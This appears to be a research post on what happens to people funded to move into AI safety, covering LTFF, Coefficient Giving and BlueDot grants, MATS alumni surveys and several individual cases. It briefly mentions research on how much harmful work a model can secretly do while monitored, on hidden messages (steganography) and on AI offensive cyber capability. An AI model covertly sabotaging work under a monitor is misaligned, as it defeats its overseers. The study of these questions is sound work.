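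This commenter compared grantmaking to a bandit problem, where a gambler learns which slot machines pay best by playing them. They argued that funders had tried supporting early-career researchers many times, and that this had not yet led to any field-changing research. They considered this evidence against such grants, though only weak evidence, since everyone knew the chance of success was low. Other approaches also needed money, and more grifters were applying now that more people knew about the funding. For these reasons, the commenter favoured raising the bar for early-career support rather than ending it. When someone objected that few funders had made a proper attempt to back creative young people, the commenter cited upskilling and career transition grants, especially the LTFF's.

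This doesn't contradict the favourable impression of the LTFF's staff, because the objection is about research breakthroughs, not employment. Every recipient of an upskilling grant could find a useful job in AI safety without changing the field, and a single breakthrough could justify a programme even if all the other recipients went back to their old work. The Transformative AI Fund openly accepts this trade-off, expecting most of its grants to yield little or nothing and a few to justify the rest. That can be a sensible way to run a fund, but a person deciding whether to leave a job for six months of study should care much more about the typical result.

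The objection is itself open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The LTFF had funded some of the independent researchers who worked on the method. Zhang's impression was that their research and similar work at Anthropic were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field told the fund that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang, who is not an expert on the subject, found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing. Either way, the example supports research grants more than grants to study.

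A higher bar for grants would probably improve the placement rate but also raise the share of recipients who would have entered the field anyway. The fund would turn away the people with the least to show an employer, and some of them may have needed the study time most.

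## One-off career transition grants from Open Philanthropy and BlueDot Impact

Some of the LTFF's grantees came back for a second or third grant. One-off transition grants, such as those from Open Philanthropy and BlueDot, can only work if the recipient finds a job or other income before the money runs out.

### Open Philanthropy's programme

Open Philanthropy started its programme in 2020, mainly to fund graduate study for people early in their careers. It later admitted people at any career stage and renamed the programme "career development and transition funding". By then, it was also willing to support unpaid internships, independent study, postdocs, professional certificates, online courses and time to explore a new career. Its examples of suitable applicants included a management consultant who wants three months to explore options and apply for jobs, a recent physics PhD who wants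 six months for machine learning and interpretability projects, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical.

The programme also covers biosecurity and other global risks, and Open Philanthropy expected a large fraction of the programme's grants to keep funding graduate study. Many of the grants therefore do not count as independent alignment grants.

Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a total of $7,486,651 for 2022–2025 in its *Support for Career Development and Transitions* record, as of June 2025. Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* listed $6,725,013 for 2022–2024. Neither record gives the number of recipients, so a placement rate can't be calculated from them. The June 2025 total would have funded roughly 260 people if the average grant was about $28,000, like the LTFF's upskilling grants,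 or about 120 if it was $63,000, the average for BlueDot's transition grants.

Open Philanthropy also helped people who lost their grants when the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed after the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. It recommended $753,162 for these individuals' career transition plans, a figure it last updated in March 2024, and recorded its grants to affected organisations separately. It didn't publish how many individuals shared the money or what they moved into.

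Following the careers of the Future Fund's grantees would be unusually informative, because they lost their funding for a reason unrelated to their work. It would show what happens to people when their grants stop, although some of these grantees had never worked on AI and others received help from Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was still running the programme in early July 2026. It was accepting applications from any country, with no closing date, and aimed to review most of them within six weeks. In May it had begun evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot, which it expected to do for several weeks, but it still made the final decisions itself.

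Coefficient Giving prefers applicants who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding comes with significant restrictions. It may turn down promising people who already have equivalent support. This preference should raise the share of grants that change recipients' careers, but it mainly tests whether applicants have other funding. Someone who would have made the same move half a year later, after saving up, could still meet this criterion.

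### Is one grant enough?

The only public estimate of how quickly the programme's recipients find work seems to be a guess by Mathieu Putz, who worked on the Open Philanthropy team that ran the programme. His Manifund profile lists him as a program associate there and a co-founder of ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety. He mentioned the transition funding in the LessWrong discussion about whether grantmakers should fund young researchers more freely.

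A frequent critic of Open Philanthropy replied that people should mostly not make large career changes based on its funding. The critic argued that a transition usually takes longer than a year, and that a second year of funding might depend on whether the grantee's work suited the funder's politics and reputation. Other commenters disputed parts of this account of how Open Philanthropy chose its grants. The critic also advised people to discount any assurance from staff about future grants. For a substantial change, the critic recommended trying to negotiate two or three years of funding, or finding a second funder to cover another year or two.

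Putz answered that the grants are one-off by default and that most recipients seem to understand this, since he thought most don't reapply. When the programme pays for independent research, staff sometimes tell the grantee that a renewal is unlikely. Most grants last less than a year, with PhDs as the main exception. He considered these terms reasonable because grantees know them when they accept, and he guessed that most can find paid positions after less than a year.

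Putz was in a good position to guess, but he gave no count. A "paid position" need not be in AI safety, so a return to web development might qualify. It is also unclear whether the year runs from the start or the end of the grant. Even if he was right about "most", almost half of the recipients could still have been without a paid position after a year.

The critic gave no figures either, but conceded that many grants could reasonably be short. The critic also granted that relying on a job within a year was not a crazy bet, because the number of organisations with money to hire might well grow. The critic still worried about people who give up a secure career and then have no slack, which leaves them vulnerable to economic pressure. The critic thought the best of them would predictably end up at the big companies that make AI more capable. If so, a grant that is too short could add to the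 workforce it was meant to counterbalance.

Asya Bergal, who co-wrote the LTFF's reports and posts as abergal, has an impression closer to Putz's. She has seen many people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. But useful work isn't always paid, so people doing it may still need another source of income.

The four recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles show how much the length of a transition varies, but they can't settle the disagreement because the funder chose them. Robi Rahman, who had a background in chemical engineering, received support for four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a master's degree in data science. He then worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and later joined MIRI's technical governance team. Bryce Cai received three to six months of support, which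 also led to a full-time job through an internship.

Alexandra Souly's transition took much longer. She left a software job at Microsoft, spent a summer studying, took a master's degree in machine learning at University College London, and interned at a research centre in Berkeley before joining what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, received a grant in early 2020 for a year of research on AI governance at two organisations. He received another in late 2021 for a PhD, so the programme's one-off rule has exceptions.

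Rahman and Souly both moved successfully into AI safety from technical backgrounds, but a six-month grant might have been enough for Rahman and far too little for Souly, who needed a new qualification first. The critic's advice therefore seems too strong as a general rule. It makes more sense for people in Souly's position, or for those who could not easily return to their old career.

### What BlueDot adds to the money

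BlueDot's Career Transition Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000. By autumn 2026, BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, or about $63,000 each. It sends smaller requests to a separate scheme, Rapid Grants. By then it had awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 Rapid Grants, or about $3,200 each. Many recipients of the LTFF's upskilling grants would probably have to apply for a Rapid Grant today.

The larger grants come with conditions and support that most independent grants lack. Recipients must work full-time on the transition and can't hold even a part-time job. This gives them more time for research than people who keep their jobs, who may get only a day or two a week, but it also removes a possible source of income if the plan fails. The maximum grant of $200,000 could pay for two years at $100,000 a year, about what the critic of Open Philanthropy recommended. The average grant would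 pay for much less.

The weekly updates partly make up for the lack of a manager. Grantees briefly report what they produced, what evidence they gathered, how their thinking changed and which decisions they face. BlueDot can then notice a stalled project within weeks, whereas a funder who reads only a final report would find out months later.

Grantees also have longer check-ins with their contact at BlueDot, every three months under the terms in force in April 2026, to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. *Uncommon career advice*, a post on the EA Forum, gives an example of the problem these check-ins address. Someone who had a year's funding for a project applied for a second year, and the funders said no. It felt to the grantee like being fired by a person they had never met. Regular conversations can't guarantee more money, but a grantee who hears of the funder's doubts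 halfway through still has time to look for a job.

Newcomers who work alone may not know who is hiring or be known to employers. BlueDot offers to introduce grantees to people with relevant expertise or opportunities where it can. It also puts them in touch with others making a similar move, which should make the work less lonely. A contact who has read six months of weekly updates could also describe the grantee's work to an employer, although BlueDot doesn't promise references.

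In April 2026, BlueDot told applicants to plan an active period of talking to people, trying short projects and applying for roles, "not six months alone with a laptop." At that time, it funded people in its own network, such as those who took or helped run its courses. By autumn anyone could apply, and the terms put more weight on producing research or other substantial output. The earliest grantees may therefore differ from later ones, which would make a combined placement rate hard to interpret.

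BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or a PhD, because it thinks a degree is not the most direct route for most people. It may well be right, but its grantees will usually finish without the kind of credential Souly had.

BlueDot appears to have published nothing about what its 84 grants led to, though it should know a good deal. Grantees who find a full-time job during the grant must tell BlueDot and return the unused money. All grantees must report at the end what they will do next, and BlueDot may contact them again later. Some of the grants are probably too recent to judge, but even a count of what grantees were doing six months after each grant ended would be more than most funders have provided. The check-ins and introductions seem sensible, but there is no public evidence yet that they help people find jobs.

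### Sean Peters's transition

Much more is known about Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer, because he received his funding through Manifund, which publishes applications, funders' comments and closing reports.

Peters already had a long career. His CV lists work on operating systems from 2013, two years at the software company Atlassian, and three at a medical research institute. He then led the software team at Vow, which makes cultivated meat. In July 2025, he published a study of how well AI models could carry out offensive cybersecurity tasks, measured by how long the same tasks take people.

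That September, Peters asked for $32,000 to work on AI safety four days a week for three months from November 1. According to Manifund's *3 Months Career Transition into AI Safety Research & Software Engineering*, $30,000 was a stipend and $2,000 was for access to AI models. He wanted to measure how much harmful work a model could secretly do while being monitored on an ordinary software task. He saw isolation as a risk because he lived in a fairly rural part of Australia, so he planned regular calls with several mentors. If he produced nothing useful and made no real connections, he planned to go back to software engineering related to safety, and to leave the field if that didn't work.

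Joel Becker had asked Peters to apply, and funded the request in full. Becker worked at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and also had a budget to give away through Manifund. He funded Peters because his METR colleagues were more excited about Peters's work than about that of any other independent person building directly on METR's work. Becker believed that Peters was spending only about a day and a half a week on it, basically for lack of money.

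If Peters would otherwise have continued at that pace, the grant paid for about 32 extra working days over three months, at roughly $1,000 a day. That is a fair rate for an experienced engineer, but most of the grant's value would have to come from what the extra time led to.

Peters had also applied to Open Philanthropy's transition programme and to the UK Alignment Fund, but neither appears in his later list of funding. They may not have rejected him, since he had promised to coordinate with the funders or withdraw if one grant met his needs.

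In November 2025, the month Peters's first grant was due to begin, Becker gave him a second grant of $41,000 for further research, including an extension of the cybersecurity study. During this period, Peters introduced himself on his website as the former head of software at Vow and now a Manifund grantee.

By April 2026, Peters had founded a small research group, Lyptus Research. In its request for more money, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, the group said it was growing to three people and had just published its first major study. Ten professional security practitioners took part in the study, and its first author was Jack Payne, a recent graduate who had joined Peters. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported the main result, that AI's offensive cyber capability had doubled every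 5.7 months since 2024. Becker thought the work was competently done and said it compared favourably with similar research by the UK AI Security Institute, though he expected all the tasks to be too easy for the newest models. Another part of the research, on how models choose when to attack, never became a finished product.

The group had also run out of money. Peters asked for $100,000 to keep it going for two months, including $20,000 in back pay for himself for February to mid-April. Becker thought it was a shame that Peters had needed to use his own money, and told him that he kept asking for too little. Manifund records $150,000 in donations to the request, nearly all of it on Becker's recommendation. Peters had by then drafted a six-month budget of $300,000, a rate at which $150,000 would last about three months.

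In his closing report, Peters put the cost of the published study at about $70,000. He had spent about $20,000 more on moving into the field, including up to two months of independent research, some travel within Australia and a couple of conferences. The total exceeded the $73,000 from his first two grants, and the third covered the difference.

Putz and his critic could both cite this case as support. Peters was running a funded research group within six months of his planned start, and he credits the first two grants with making that possible. However, his income still came from grants. The three months he first asked for did not get him to a stable job, and he needed three grants totaling $223,000, although the last was for a team rather than for him alone. The shortfall in his pay began in February, just after those three months would have ended.

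He also had advantages that most people changing careers lack: more than a decade of experience, a published study, and a funder's invitation to apply. If he still went about ten weeks without full pay, a newcomer with a single six-month grant should probably have savings for a longer gap.

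## Where MATS alumni went, and how many stayed on grants

Peters left an unusually full public record, but he is only one person. The most comparable large group with data on later work is the alumni of MATS, a mentored fellowship in alignment research. Many of them went on to work independently, some on grants from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. By MATS's count, about four in five alumni work in the field, but that includes people still living on grants. The best-documented version of the figure also comes from a survey that more than half of the alumni did not answer.

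### How similar MATS fellows are to independent grantees

MATS fellows spend ten to twelve weeks on a research project with a mentor, often someone at a frontier lab or an AI safety nonprofit. For the programme that began in September 2026, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, explained in a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that fellows get grants from a third party, while MATS provides housing, an office and mentorship. Fellows are not employees, so on paper they are in much the same position as someone with an LTFF grant.

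MATS fellows most resemble independent grantees during the extension, the extra months in which selected fellows continue their research. In spring 2024, according to MATS, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding to join, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. They were independent grantees with an office and some support. By the summer 2026 programme, MATS was advertising a fully funded extension of six to twelve months, which about 75% of fellows enter. Recent alumni may therefore have done a year of research without applying for a grant themselves.

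Even in 2024, MATS fellows had advantages over people who study alone. Kidd told the podcast that fellows can leave with a paper, a reference from a senior researcher, and the credibility of having passed a demanding selection process. In the latest round, MATS had accepted about 7% of applicants who completed the second stage.

On the EA Forum, Kidd argued that MATS should be compared with junior researchers who apply for funding and move to a research hub hoping to find a mentor. He wrote that many rejected applicants are very proficient, and that some have no better option than MATS because independent research would be worse for them. Kidd runs the programme, so he has a reason to favour it, but he is probably right that most people this early in their careers do better with a mentor. MATS alumni should therefore be more successful than solitary grantees, both because they had help and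 because MATS picked them from a large pool.

MATS is less useful than an internship in that it has no research job to offer at the end, so most fellows have to apply elsewhere. An intern's manager may have a post to fill, and the intern can move into it if the work goes well. A MATS mentor can sometimes hire a fellow, but a mentor whose team isn't hiring can offer only a reference. One alumnus told MATS that they were about to join the Anthropic team of Evan Hubinger, who has been one of the programme's most influential mentors.

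### The 2024 alumni survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 responses, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control. (Control means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers.) Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and MATS reported a combined figure of 78%.

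The 78% is about 56 people, of whom 35 were working or interning and 21 were independent, so more than a third of the 56 had no employer. It is reasonable to include the independent researchers when measuring how many alumni still do alignment research. For measuring how many people find a job after a period of funded research, 49% is the better figure, although it includes interns.

The survey category "conducting alignment research independently" doesn't specify how people were funded, so some of the 21 may have been living on savings rather than a grant. As with repeat grants, it is also unclear who chose to be independent and who couldn't find a job. Alumni's written career plans include both kinds. One had about ten project ideas and wanted to pursue them independently. Another had been applying for years to any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, had tried working on short-term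 grants, and found it too stressful. A third had learned that independent research is "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and was grateful for the people they had met through MATS.

PhD students are also hard to classify. MATS quotes one alumnus who was continuing their MATS research in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, and another who had returned to a PhD at Imperial College and was trying to build a project on an idea from the programme. Each could reasonably have ticked "working" or "independently".

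The answers about job applications give a rough check on the 49%. Since MATS, 54% of respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who shared details, 64% had accepted an offer. If that share held for all 39, about 25 people, or roughly a third of all respondents, had found a job this way. Others may have founded an organisation, returned to a post they already had, or joined a former mentor without a formal application. Some were still looking, since 39% of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations.

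Only one respondent (1.4%) said they had moved into making AI more capable, a figure MATS corrected from 7%. Three eligible alumni had chosen that category, but two answered too late to be counted. Including them would raise the share to 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because it would still leave out other people who answered late. The categories also overlap. Some alumni on safety teams at labs selected both alignment and capabilities, and in the EA Forum copy of the survey report, MATS quotes one of the three as working on alignment and pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model.

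### What the missing answers could change

The larger problem is that about 85 alumni did not respond. The true share could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of them were doing alignment research, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were.

More generally, if *n* of *N* alumni answer a survey and *s* of those respondents are in the field, the true share of alumni in the field must lie between *s*/*N* and (*s* + *N* − *n*)/*N*. The gap between these bounds is the share of alumni who didn't answer, in this case 54 percentage points, so better questions would not have narrowed it.

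| What alumni were doing | Respondents | Share of the 72 respondents | Possible share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | about 35 | 49% | 22–76% |
| Independent alignment research | about 21 | 29% | 13–68% |
| Either of these | about 56 | 78% | 36–90% |

Of the people who answered, 78% were in the field. Non-response bias probably makes that figure too high, though it would be very strange if no non-respondents were in the field. If they were half as likely as respondents to be, the true share would be about 57%. The bias could also be small, because people with demanding jobs at labs ignore surveys too.

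MATS acknowledged that the survey data was incomplete. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at labs, someone from the programme replied that MATS was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, since this information was usually public, and would share the results.

The survey is also weak evidence about what MATS or any grant caused. Among respondents, 78% said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme, and 10% said MATS had sped it up by more than six months. These are self-reports, and the 78% includes people who answered only "possibly". The critical answers may be more useful, because people who volunteer them have less reason to flatter the programme. One alumnus thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another found MATS slightly negative overall because it made them feel they had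 no place in the AI safety community, and said it had slowed their involvement.

### The extension fellows of spring 2024

Fellows in the spring 2024 extension resemble LTFF grantees more closely, because they needed outside funding to take part. Of 50 applicants, 36 joined the extension, which ran from April 1 to July 25. About 45% worked at an AI safety office in London, 11% at one in Berkeley and the rest remotely. Mentors usually spent less time with fellows than during the main programme, though MATS gave every fellow a research manager.

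MATS followed up about five months after the extension ended, with data up to early December 2024. Of the 36 people who took part, 18 answered. MATS gives most of the results as percentages of those 18, so each person accounts for almost six percentage points. The headcounts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Destination in December 2024 | People | Share of the 18 respondents |
|---|---|---|
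| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Established organisation | 3 | 17% |
| New safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Building skills in an industry job outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |
| No employment | 3 | 17% |

MATS's summary lists only 6%, or one person, at a technical safety organisation. Further down, it lists about 17% at established organisations, and the table adds up to 18 people only with this larger figure. The difference matters to anyone hoping for a safety job, because the larger group probably includes someone who took a non-safety technical role at a frontier lab.

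Independent research was the most common destination, six times as common as a job at a technical safety organisation. MATS reports that 61% of respondents, or 11 people, worked full-time on AI safety. These 11 must include at least three of the six independent researchers, even if they also include every PhD student, founder and employee of an established organisation, and they may include all six.

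MATS says that most of the fellows aimed to join a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. At least one who had tried was unemployed. Another fellow got a job at a safety organisation and said they probably wouldn't have got it without MATS. Two of the PhD students had made a PhD their first choice, and the founder had planned to start an organisation, so those plans seem to have been easier to carry out.

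Their mentors had been more optimistic. MATS asked mentors what each of 56 fellows in the winter 2023–24 main programme, just before this extension, could achieve. The mentors thought 41%, about 23 people, could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. Both results can be true, because the mentors were judging ability without a deadline, and anyone who got an offer straight away had little reason to join the extension. But if the estimates of mentors who know a fellow's work well can differ this much from what happens within half a year, a grantee should be cautious about similar encouragement.

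About 75% of the fellows finished and published something, though this could be a blog post or a codebase as well as a paper. MATS is inconsistent about how many had a peer-reviewed paper, giving 57% of the whole cohort in one place and 57% of those who published in another, which would be about 43% of the cohort. Either share is high for a four-month project, so a lack of publications can't fully explain the difficulty in finding jobs. In a survey of 16 fellows near the end of the extension, most worried about whether they had enough technical experience, and some said that top labs ask for three to five years of engineering.

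The three unemployed people worried MATS most. MATS counted as employment any paid position in a company, academia or another programme that provides an income and professional contact. It thought it reasonable for people to need some time after the extension to apply for jobs, but not five months, and it called these cases a partial failure on its part to prepare people for what came next. It identified three common causes: too few backup plans, difficulty moving from a supervised programme to industry, and not enough skill or research experience. It proposed offering career coaching during the extension and identifying fellows at risk early, such as those with visa problems.

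Half the cohort is missing from the data, so the true unemployment rate could be anywhere from 8% (3 of 36) to 58% (21 of 36), and the share in independent research could be anywhere from 17% to 67%. MATS says the results matched what its staff had seen and heard informally, which makes the extremes less likely but doesn't establish the exact rates.

MATS doesn't seem to have published separate outcomes for the 26 fellows in the previous extension, which would help to show whether this cohort was typical. Those fellows should be among the 157 alumni in the 2024 survey, since their main programme was in summer 2023, so that survey is the nearest available comparison. Its share of independent researchers, 29%, is close to the 33% here. If people did independent research only briefly before taking a job, one would expect a clearly lower share among the surveyed alumni, some of whom had left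 the programme two years earlier. Neither group shows signs that people quickly move on, but both are too small and too incomplete to settle the point.

### The claim that 80% work in AI safety

By January 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows. Kidd said on the podcast that 80% of them had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, but he added that some of the 80% were independent researchers funded by Coefficient Giving or the LTFF, which he considered a fine situation. He thought about 98% of the fellows were employed in some capacity.

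It isn't clear which alumni the 80% covers. MATS applied the figure to its alumni in general when it announced the summer 2026 programme on the EA Forum. But when it advertised the same programme on a mailing list for language researchers, it limited the figure to people who graduated before 2025, as it had in an earlier call for applications. The narrower version is more credible, because many of the 2025 fellows would still have been in the extension. If that version is right, one can't multiply 446 by 80% and conclude that 357 alumni work in the field.

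We don't know how many of the 80% live on grants. If the split from the 2024 survey still held, about 50% of alumni would have jobs or internships and 30% would be independent. There is some reason to think the share with jobs has grown since then. In the earlier call, MATS said that its alumni in the field included more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and METR. Since the total in the field can't have exceeded 357, at least 56% of them were at an organisation. The equivalent share in the 2024 survey was 63%, so this minimum is consistent with no change, but the true share could be much higher. Hiring has also grown. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling.

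MATS doesn't seem to have published a report on an alumni survey from 2025, so outsiders can't check the response rate or how it counted people it couldn't reach. The 98% employment figure is the hardest to reconcile with earlier evidence, because three of only 18 extension fellows had no employment in December 2024. Those three may well have found work since, and MATS may count someone with a new grant as employed "in some capacity". If grants do count, the 98% would mainly show that nearly all alumni have some income, not that they have jobs.

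### Counts from public profiles

For *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?*, Christopher Clay used LinkedIn profiles instead of a survey to look up 647 current and former participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including MATS. Of these, 72 (11.1%) had gone on to another fellowship. This surprised him, because he had chosen programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job.

A further fellowship is in some ways like a further grant, since it pays for a few more months without leading to a permanent post. One reader of Clay's analysis wondered how many people do a second fellowship mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant. Others may have good reasons for doing one, and another reader compared it to doing several internships as a student before choosing an employer.

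Of the 218 MATS participants, 15 (6.9%) did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 17 of the 84 (20.2%) at ERA, also a research fellowship. Clay suggests that ERA is partly a step towards other programmes, while MATS is often people's last. The MATS figure is probably too low, because Clay seems to have counted only fellowships at other programmes, and a reader with figures on MATS reported that about 10% of each cohort had done MATS before. His sample also includes people who were still in their fellowship and couldn't yet have started another.

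Clay's method doesn't rely on survey responses, and it uses the same source for all nine programmes. But it finds only people who list the fellowship on LinkedIn. He estimates that this is a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, he found 218 profiles when the programme claimed 446 fellows, or 49%, hardly better than the response rate in 2024. The missing alumni could differ from the others in either direction. One reader pointed out that people who have left AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profiles because new employers don't recognise the name, while senior people may remove it to get fewer unwanted messages. The reader thought the first more likely.

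Clay also reports that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them in the nonprofit sector. He calls the figure preliminary because he produced it very quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as AI safety. In reply to a reader's question, he estimated that about 30 alumni worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams.

Clay's 80%, the 78% from the 2024 survey and the 80% that MATS now advertises are not independent estimates. A third of Clay's profiles belong to MATS participants, and both his method and the survey are more likely to include people who still identify with the field. If the people who left are hard to find, every count of this kind will be too high, and comparing the counts won't reveal the error.

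BlueDot Impact's count for its 2022 alignment course has a better denominator, because BlueDot tried to trace all 342 people it had offered a place. It used LinkedIn, personal websites, blog posts and a January 2024 survey. From their applications, it estimated that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. By the time of the analysis, 123 were working on it roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

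BlueDot's 36% presumably counts anyone it couldn't find as not working in the field, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. The lower bound for MATS, also 36%, is calculated the same way, but BlueDot's figure can't be compared directly with 78% or 80%. BlueDot was also much less selective, making offers to 76% of its applicants, while MATS accepts only a small fraction. People with LTFF upskilling grants had more time and money than BlueDot's students but usually less support than MATS fellows, so their placement rate may fall somewhere in the wide range between the two.

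The starting figure of 18 is the most valuable part of BlueDot's count, because the surveys of MATS alumni have no equivalent. It still doesn't show how many of the other 105 would have entered anyway. BlueDot's own evidence suggests that a large majority might have, since 85 of them had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot believes that the course helped these people find good roles sooner. The remaining 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot concludes from their plans and survey answers that most of them would not be in the field without the course. (In its conclusion, "most of the 20" becomes simply 20.)

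Even for those 20, the course may have had little to do with the change. AI safety attracted far more attention in 2023 than in 2022, and some people would have become interested without the course. BlueDot also didn't reliably record attendance in 2022, so some of the 342 may have attended very little of the course.

BlueDot spent roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That works out to about £1,400 per person if the course brought in all 105 people, or about £7,500 if it brought in only the 20.

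## Grantees who joined AI labs or founded organisations

Alumni counts give a rough idea of how many people stay in AI safety, but they don't show how any one person got from a stipend to a job. Published papers and grant reports make it possible to trace at least part of that path for a few grantees. These people are easy to study because they wrote a widely cited paper, founded a prominent organisation, or had a fund manager who wrote about them at length, so their careers can't be used to estimate a success rate for all grantees.

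### The sparse autoencoder researchers

The LTFF paid independent researchers to work on sparse autoencoders. According to the fund's report on May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang and colleagues, Zhang believes that Anthropic later hired some of them to continue their interpretability research. The report doesn't name those hired, but published papers confirm that Hoagy Cunningham was one.

In October 2022, the LTFF gave Cunningham $20,000 for six months of research on preventing steganography, which means hiding messages in something that looks ordinary. He then joined MATS and changed topic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to small, openly available language models. The paper's five authors had quite different sources of support.

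| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Independent grants | Latest documented position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | EleutherAI and MATS | LTFF: $20,000 (October 2022) and $35,923 (October 2023) | Anthropic, by May 2024 |
| Aidan Ewart | EleutherAI and Bristol AI Safety Centre | LTFF: $7,929 (October 2023) and $23,159 (March 2024) | MATS extension, on the second grant |
| Logan Riggs | EleutherAI | LTFF: $40,000 each in January 2022, September 2022 and October 2023 | Research on the third grant |
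| Robert Huben | None given | Open Philanthropy, amount not stated | Not traced |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | – | Goodfire, by June 2025 |

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. Riggs appears in the LTFF's lists as Logan Smith. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, gives his full name as Logan Riggs Smith and shows that the paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading conference. "Not traced" means the same as in the table of 2019 grantees.

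The group was trying to solve a basic problem in interpretability. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling neurons one by one doesn't explain much. One possible cause is superposition, where a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of possible neuron activity instead of its own neuron. This works only if few features are active at once, because otherwise they interfere with one another.

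A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover those directions. It takes a list of numbers *x*, which describes the language model's internal activity at one point in a text, and computes

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

Training sets the values of *M* and *b*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of *M* is a candidate feature, and the matching entry of *c* gives its strength. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activity as *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*. Training minimises

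‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activity pattern from only a few of them. A larger *α* gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. In one comparison, the group used twice as many candidate features as there were numbers in *x*, which would be 1,024 for the smaller of its two main models, where *x* has 512 numbers.

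To test whether the features meant anything, the group had GPT-4 describe the kind of text that activated each one. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the group scored the feature by how well the predictions correlated with its real activity. By this measure, the features were much easier to interpret than those from comparable methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. When the group removed a feature that responded to apostrophes, the main effect was that the model became less likely to predict an "s" next.

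Anthropic was working on the same thing. On October 4, 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a very small, one-layer language model. Cunningham was not a co-author of the paper.

The two projects probably resembled each other because they grew out of the same public research. Cunningham and colleagues took the problem of neurons with several meanings partly from a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and others, and Olah was the contact for Anthropic's paper. The mathematical technique dates from the 1990s, so it was natural to try it once researchers suspected superposition. People outside the labs could also try it on small open models.

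This overlap should have made Cunningham unusually easy for Anthropic to assess. His code was public, and Anthropic's researchers could compare his choices with their own on how many features to look for, how strongly to penalise them and how to check that they meant something. Anthropic's results may have been much more valuable, as the senior figure told the LTFF, but that need not have made Cunningham a weaker candidate, because a hiring team cares about what a person can do next.

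Cunningham had joined Anthropic by May 21, 2024, less than eight months after his second grant. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published that day, lists him as an Anthropic author and applies sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. He also co-wrote a note for Anthropic's interpretability team on better ways to train sparse autoencoders, so he was continuing the same research and had not moved to a job making models more capable.

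In June 2024, Anthropic told engineers that it expected engineering to be one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability, and encouraged them to apply. Cunningham had already joined by then, so this doesn't explain his hiring, but it suggests that he learned the method at a good time.

The grants' contribution is harder to determine. The LTFF lists its sparse autoencoder grants to Cunningham and Riggs, and a part-time interpretability grant to Ewart, under October 2023, the month after their paper appeared. Cunningham's was partly for drafting a paper by the end of his time at MATS, so he presumably applied earlier and may have been relying on the money. Riggs was already receiving LTFF support when the paper came out, but his two grants from 2022 were for other projects, one on language model tools for alignment researchers and the other on how training shapes a model's values.

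The earlier grants may therefore have helped mostly by giving Cunningham and Riggs time in the field, which they later used for something better than their original plans. Cunningham might also have joined MATS and worked on sparse autoencoders without his first grant.

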